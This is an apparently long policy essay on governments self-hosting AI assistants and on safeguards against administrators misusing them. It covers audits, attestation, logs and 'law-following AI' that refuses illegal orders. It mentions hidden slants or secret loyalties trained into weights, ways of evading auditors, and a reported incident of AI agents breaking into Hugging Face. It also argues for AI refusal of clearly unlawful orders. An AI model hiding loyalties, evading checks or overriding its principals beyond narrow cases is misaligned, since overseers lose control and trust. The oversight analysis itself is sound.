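On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models that initially offered only Gemini. In a memo that month, the Air Force told staff that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Air Force had planned to close it in 2026. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it, and they had three weeks to save their work, without an export tool, before their chat histories and workspaces became unavailable. Self-hosting had protected these users from a vendor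 withdrawing its product, but their own administration could still close the service.

The memo tied the date to the end of NIPRGPT's contract. Air Force secretary Troy Meink later said that adopting GenAI.mil meant "phasing out legacy AI systems" and "simplifying our capabilities", and the service's information office praised the move to a single secure platform, MeriTalk reported. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold. In November 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military buyers to take a "commercial first" approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force IT Leaders Adopt Commercial-First Strategy*.

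None of these official reasons was that NIPRGPT gave worse answers. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, came closest to that argument in September 2026, when he contrasted the old "homebrew, bespoke models" with the frontier models on GenAI.mil. He said that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, and that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had now used the new platform. Better models can't explain all of that increase, because NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 users by December 2025, before most staff could have tried GenAI.mil. The closure is therefore stronger evidence of a policy of buying commercial software than of an intolerable capability gap, though the laboratory's own hopes suggest that capability played some part.

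The move gave some influence over what the military could do back to vendors. The Pentagon had intended to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, but Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose, and Claude stayed off the platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026. With several vendors to choose from, the department could do without the one that objected. It could have run a downloaded model without any vendor's agreement, subject to the terms of the licence.

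Other services kept more of their own capacity. The Army returned its in-house CamoGPT to research and development and gave staff a separate workspace with more than 23 models from industry, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*. The Coast Guard kept improving its own chatbot while using GenAI.mil. This costs more than a single platform, but the government keeps people who know how to run a model if a vendor leaves.

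### Where the lag matters

A lag of six months or a year probably matters little for letters and summaries, which make up much of what officials do with AI. NIPRGPT's main uses were summarising documents, drafting them and writing code, and in the French trial 71 per cent of uses involved producing something, such as a draft, a translation or a table. A model that writes clear letters about parking permits will write them just as well after a competitor releases a better model. Fine-tuning can also make up for a model's general lag on a narrow task, as it did for Ticino's translations.

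An Air Force IT leader defended buying off-the-shelf products by saying the "85 percent" solution was often good enough. The same reasoning supports using an adequate open-weight model, but it has limits. A two-year lag can leave a model poor at following instructions, and a wrong date in a benefits letter harms the claimant however well the letter reads. Index scores are of little help in predicting such mistakes. A ministry would learn more by having two models draft a few hundred of its own past letters and counting the errors.

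Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps to reconcile a department's accounts, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish correctly in about 37 per cent of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.5 per cent per step, it will do so in about 61 per cent. A difference that an official would not notice in a single letter therefore raises the success rate by about two-thirds. Real agents can catch some of their own errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

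AISI's measurements support this. On its narrow cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that require a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was four months on short tasks and seven on long ones. These results cover one model in one field, but a government that plans to hand whole procedures to AI agents should expect to give up more by self-hosting than one that wants help with drafting.

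Cyber defence suffers most because it depends on the defender's ability relative to the attacker's. AISI found that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A security team that searches its own software with the weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one would find.

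Attackers can download open-weight models too. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A ministry that takes weeks to install updates is therefore exposed to anyone with an open-weight model and a modest budget, whatever model its own staff use.

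An open-weight model is still useful to defenders, particularly in an emergency. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Washington withdrew Fable from foreigners in June, but it can't withdraw a model that another government runs on its own machines, even during an attack. Governments would probably do best to rent the strongest model available for finding flaws in software that isn't secret, and to keep an open one ready for incidents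 and for systems whose details must stay on site.

The lag therefore gives governments a reason to rent models for long agent work and cyber defence, but much less reason to rent them for letters, summaries and briefings, where they lose the least capability by self-hosting. An administrator can also most easily influence what officials write in these tasks, and self-hosting removes an outside party that might have noticed.

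## Rules that could bind the people who run the system

When a government hosts its own assistant, no vendor monitors how officials use it, so any outside check has to come from the law or from how the state sets up the system. Most current rules concern purchases from companies, so they bind vendors much more tightly than administrators.

### The US neutrality order

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).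 Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

The White House budget office (OMB) turned these principles into purchasing rules that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts for language models to include compliance terms, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must request the vendor's usage policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. They may also request system prompts, details of filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow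 them there too. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

Departments have since put the principles into contracts in different ways. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for its buyers and reminded them that compliance was mandatory. The General Services Administration (GSA) was more cautious. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's clause, effective from 19 October, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually. They must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model more biased, less truthful or less restrained by its safeguards, which gives agencies that rent models some protection against undisclosed changes.

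### Who decides what is neutral

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors run their own bias tests, choose how much detail to disclose and receive the complaints. Hickok's organisation has long lobbied for stricter purchasing rules. The point about complaints is slightly overstated, because OMB's memo also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations. But it doesn't require agencies to pass those reports to anyone outside the executive.

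GSA's clause lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend the model at any time. These powers are useful against a vendor that slants its product, but an administration could also use them against a vendor whose model accurately describes the failure of one of the administration's policies.

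Hickok thinks enforcement has already been selective. A coalition that included her organisation warned OMB that Grok, which had spread claims of "white genocide" and Holocaust-denial talking points, violated the order, but agencies kept expanding their use of Grok. The government's version may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders can't test it.

Forethought supports both principles and wants them refined and written into statute. A statute would remain in force after a change of president, and the courts could interpret it. Congress would still have to define neutrality in a way that both parties could accept. A test that compares how a model treats opposing subjects, as in consistency training, would help, but someone would have to choose the subjects.

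### Models the government runs itself

The US rules cover self-hosted models only in part. OMB's requirements apply to any model an agency buys, however the agency later deploys or modifies it, but a footnote exempts models downloaded under a free open-source licence. OMB says the agency "should" still check whether such a model fits the principles before using it.

An agency that develops its own model has to consider whether to apply the rules. OMB expects it to document how it trained and evaluated the model, which controls it built in and how it deals with users' feedback. The agency writes this account itself, and OMB's memo doesn't provide for an outside reviewer. GSA's clause doesn't cover such models, because it applies only when the government buys AI.

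Even when an agency buys a model, the duties fall mainly on the vendor. If the agency added a hidden instruction to a neutral model to defend the department's decisions, that would conflict with the purpose of the order, but the memo doesn't assign anyone outside the agency to look for it. OMB even lists customisable system instructions among the features an agency may want to ask vendors about.

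GSA's clause gives developers a reason to make their models fully open. Contractors don't have to pass down its requirements on foreign control for fully open models, but they do for models released only as weights. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A vendor's usage policy therefore restrains an agency only where it doesn't conflict with the government's terms.

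### What the EU requires of a public body

The EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A ministry that builds an assistant around downloaded weights for its own staff can be both.

The duties under the EU's AI Act depend mostly on what the assistant does. A tool that only drafts letters and summaries carries few duties. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including deciding who is entitled to public benefits and monitoring employees' performance. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and complete a conformity assessment before anyone uses it. A public body that deploys the system must assign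 competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effects on fundamental rights. It must also tell its employees before using the system at work.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment. There is an exception for systems that only carry out a preparatory task. A ministry might argue that it covers an assistant that drafts replies to benefit claimants, since an official decides what to send. But if officials usually send the draft, a missing guidance note can determine the outcome of the claim.

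A public body takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A public body could therefore take on these duties by retraining the model, or by using an unchanged drafting tool to rank benefit claims.

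Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, an organisation that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion more tokens at the same model size. Retraining on a few hundred examples can be enough to change a model's politics, and it would not trigger a provider's duties unless the system was also high-risk.

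Under the EU AI Act, national regulators can demand documentation and training data for high-risk systems. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine public bodies, so a ministry may face weaker penalties than a company for breaking the rules. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and it contains no general duty of political neutrality.

### Showing what changed

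Neither the American nor the European rules would reliably expose a change to an ordinary office assistant's instructions. A government could expose such changes itself by publishing the system prompt and a dated record of every change to the prompt, filters, routing and document collection. This would limit the administrator's power to give hidden instructions. xAI and Anthropic already publish prompts for their consumer chatbots, but governments rarely do. Citizens could enforce publication through freedom of information law. The safeguard fails if the administrator publishes one prompt and runs another. Instructions that protect the system from attack may have to stay secret, but an auditor could still see them.

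Cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed, make it harder to substitute another model. An auditor has to record them for the adapters, prompt and routing rules as well as the main weights. Even then, an administrator could show the auditor the approved file and load a different one.

Remote attestation is designed to prevent this. As the software loads, the hardware measures it and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. An outsider then compares the signed measurement with the approved one. Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, its cloud service for AI requests. An iPhone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. A ministry could likewise set its computers to connect only to an approved assistant, though no government is known to have built this for its civil servants. Attestation shows which model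 is running but not whether it is any good, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Logs make it harder for officials to deny later what the assistant did. Forethought proposes comprehensive logging of US government AI use and would make the logs federal records, which officials may not delete at will. Deletions can be detected if each entry includes the hash of the previous one and somebody outside the agency regularly receives the latest hash, because removing an entry breaks the chain. An archive authority or a court would enforce the duty to keep the logs. GSA chose not to treat conversations with its GSAi chatbot as federal records, so treating logs from such tools as federal records remains a proposal.

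Permanent logs would also let managers search years of their staff's questions. It would be safer to keep the text sealed and open it only for an inspector, a court or the official concerned. Even if the logs count as official records, archive rules eventually allow agencies to destroy many kinds of record. Forethought suggests adding software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body such as a special court or a congressional committee. This could catch abuses in progress, but somebody would have to define "suspicious", and too many false alarms would lead the oversight body to ignore the reports.

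### Sharing the decision

Requiring a second body's approval limits what one team can change alone. The assistant's software could load a new prompt or new weights only after two separate institutions had signed them digitally. France already has a similar approval procedure for large digital projects, which need a favourable opinion from DINUM, the state's digital directorate. DINUM consults the cybersecurity agency and the budget directorate before giving its opinion.

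This kind of review can change a decision. Stéphanie Schaer, then head of DINUM, told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that the directorate had expressed many reservations about an interim hosting plan for the national health data platform. The government dropped the plan and sped up the platform's move to a trusted host. But the project cost too little to require DINUM's opinion, and the ministry had asked for it voluntarily. A new system prompt costs nothing, so a cost threshold would never trigger a review. A second signature also adds little protection if both institutions answer to the same minister, or if the reviewer signs without reading.

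The legal form of such a rule matters too. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, reminded Schaer that ministers had promised to move the health platform but that it had taken a law to start the process. Schaer replied that most ministries had followed the government's earlier circular on cloud hosting. Both may be right, but a prime minister can withdraw a circular far more easily than a law.

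Using several suppliers limits the influence of any one developer or vendor. Officials can compare models, and a hidden slant in one won't affect every answer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments procure military AI from multiple providers. Japan's Gennai and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil already offer models from several companies, and purchasing rules could require others to do the same. Using several suppliers does little to restrain the administrator, who can give every model the same instructions. It also weakens each vendor's power to refuse, as the Pentagon showed when it went ahead without Claude. Having several administrators, as in Germany, does more to contain a political slant.

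### Letting outsiders test the system

Independent audits make it harder to hide a slant in the weights. Auditors need copies of the model from before and after each round of retraining, the training examples used, and access to the live assistant. Public audit offices could do this work if they had the staff. Forethought wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security. US inspectors general already audit government software, but the personnel office missed every deadline when its inspector general asked for information about the mass email system. Auditors therefore need to be able to take copies without the agency's cooperation. Even with full access to the weights, they may miss a secret loyalty if they don't have the original training data.

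Parliaments and courts limit the executive's power to judge its own system alone. The French inquiry questioned DINUM's leaders under oath, and a US judge ordered DOGE to hand over records. But legislators learn from testimony only what officials know and choose to explain. A parliament could learn more by giving its research staff accounts on the ministries' assistant and having them ask it the same questions every week. Legislators often lack the expertise to use such access well. Forethought suggests training, fellowships for technical experts and reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Access also achieves little if the majority doesn't want to embarrass its own government, or if the system is classified.

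The table compares how these safeguards work in the two main arrangements.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | With self-hosted weights | With a vendor's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and change records | Some consumer chatbots, including Grok | The state can publish everything | The vendor may keep its own instructions secret |
| Proof of which weights are running | Apple's cloud; only a proposal for government assistants | The state can install it on its own machines | The vendor has to build it and publish the measurements |
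| Approval by a second body | Large French projects; only a proposal for prompts | Can cover both prompts and weights | Covers prompts; the vendor can still change the weights unless the contract forbids it |
| Logs as public records | Only a proposal for everyday assistants | The state may have the only copy | The vendor may have a second copy, unless the contract bans retention |
| Independent audit | US inspectors general, for software generally | Auditors can get the weights but usually not the original training data | Auditors usually get neither |
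| Several suppliers | Gennai and GenAI.mil | The state can keep several models ready | The state needs several contracts |
| Access for parliament and courts | French inquiry; US court orders | The whole system is within the country's jurisdiction | A foreign vendor's records may be out of reach |

Self-hosting makes most of these safeguards easier to build because the state can grant access to the whole system, but the state can also refuse them more easily because no outside company holds any of the evidence.

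### Software that refuses illegal orders

All these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem, often after the harm has occurred. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI itself should refuse to break the law. The paper considers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. These agents would serve the people they act for only within the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal methods of carrying out lawful ones.

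The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble. A human official may fear being prosecuted or sued for breaking the law, but an AI agent doesn't. In the paper's example, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune.

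O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should have to reach a minimum score on a test of compliance with the law before they are deployed in government roles where lawlessness would endanger life or liberty. They also suggest that courts could annul regulatory directives issued by AI henchmen, and that Congress could let people sue the federal government for the harm such agents cause. AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but those instructions fall short of a legal requirement with an independent test.

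It is hard to decide which laws an agent should have to follow. The paper puts the constitution and core criminal law well ahead of rules such as the ban on jaywalking. It also expresses doubt that an agent should obey every law perfectly, because officials and courts tolerate some minor violations and legal systems develop partly through disobedience. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that designers would have to choose how an agent interprets the law, such as whether it follows a statute's wording or its purpose. Copies of one agent would then apply that choice across a whole administration.

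Deciding who interprets the law is harder still. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would tie it to a human authority. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, and the prediction would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, since neither makes an act lawful. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and the 2025 paper leaves open whether Congress could require agents to reject one. If the agents followed the courts instead, a single judge could change how all of them behave at once. The paper suggests sending disputes about the agents' legal duties to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

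### Should software overrule a minister?

Critics can fairly object that an assistant, unlike a minister, does not answer to parliament, voters or anyone else. If it refuses a lawful instruction because it has misread a statute, the people who trained it have unintentionally blocked an elected government. They might also do so deliberately, by training it to treat policies they dislike as illegal.

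An elected minister has no right to give illegal orders. If the housing ministry's assistant refuses to send letters announcing a rent subsidy cut that parliament hasn't approved, it is upholding parliament's authority over the minister. O'Keefe, Winter and their co-authors consider democratically enacted law a much more legitimate limit on an AI system than moral principles from outside the law. After a refusal, the minister can still ask an official to send the letters, and the official can object, comply or resign.

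That reply is convincing when the law is clear and officials can still do the work. It is weaker when lawyers disagree, and if AI agents have replaced the staff, a refusal amounts to a veto. A sensible rule would limit refusal to clear and serious violations. In doubtful cases, the assistant would state its concern and send the question to a human lawyer. If the minister still wanted to go ahead, she could give a written direction, which the log would preserve for parliament and the courts.

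When a government hosts a model's weights itself, the administrator can train out even a carefully designed refusal. As one possible remedy, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the government to run its AI agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents. This would use much the same technology as attestation, and the body that certified the agents would have to be independent of the ministry that ran them.
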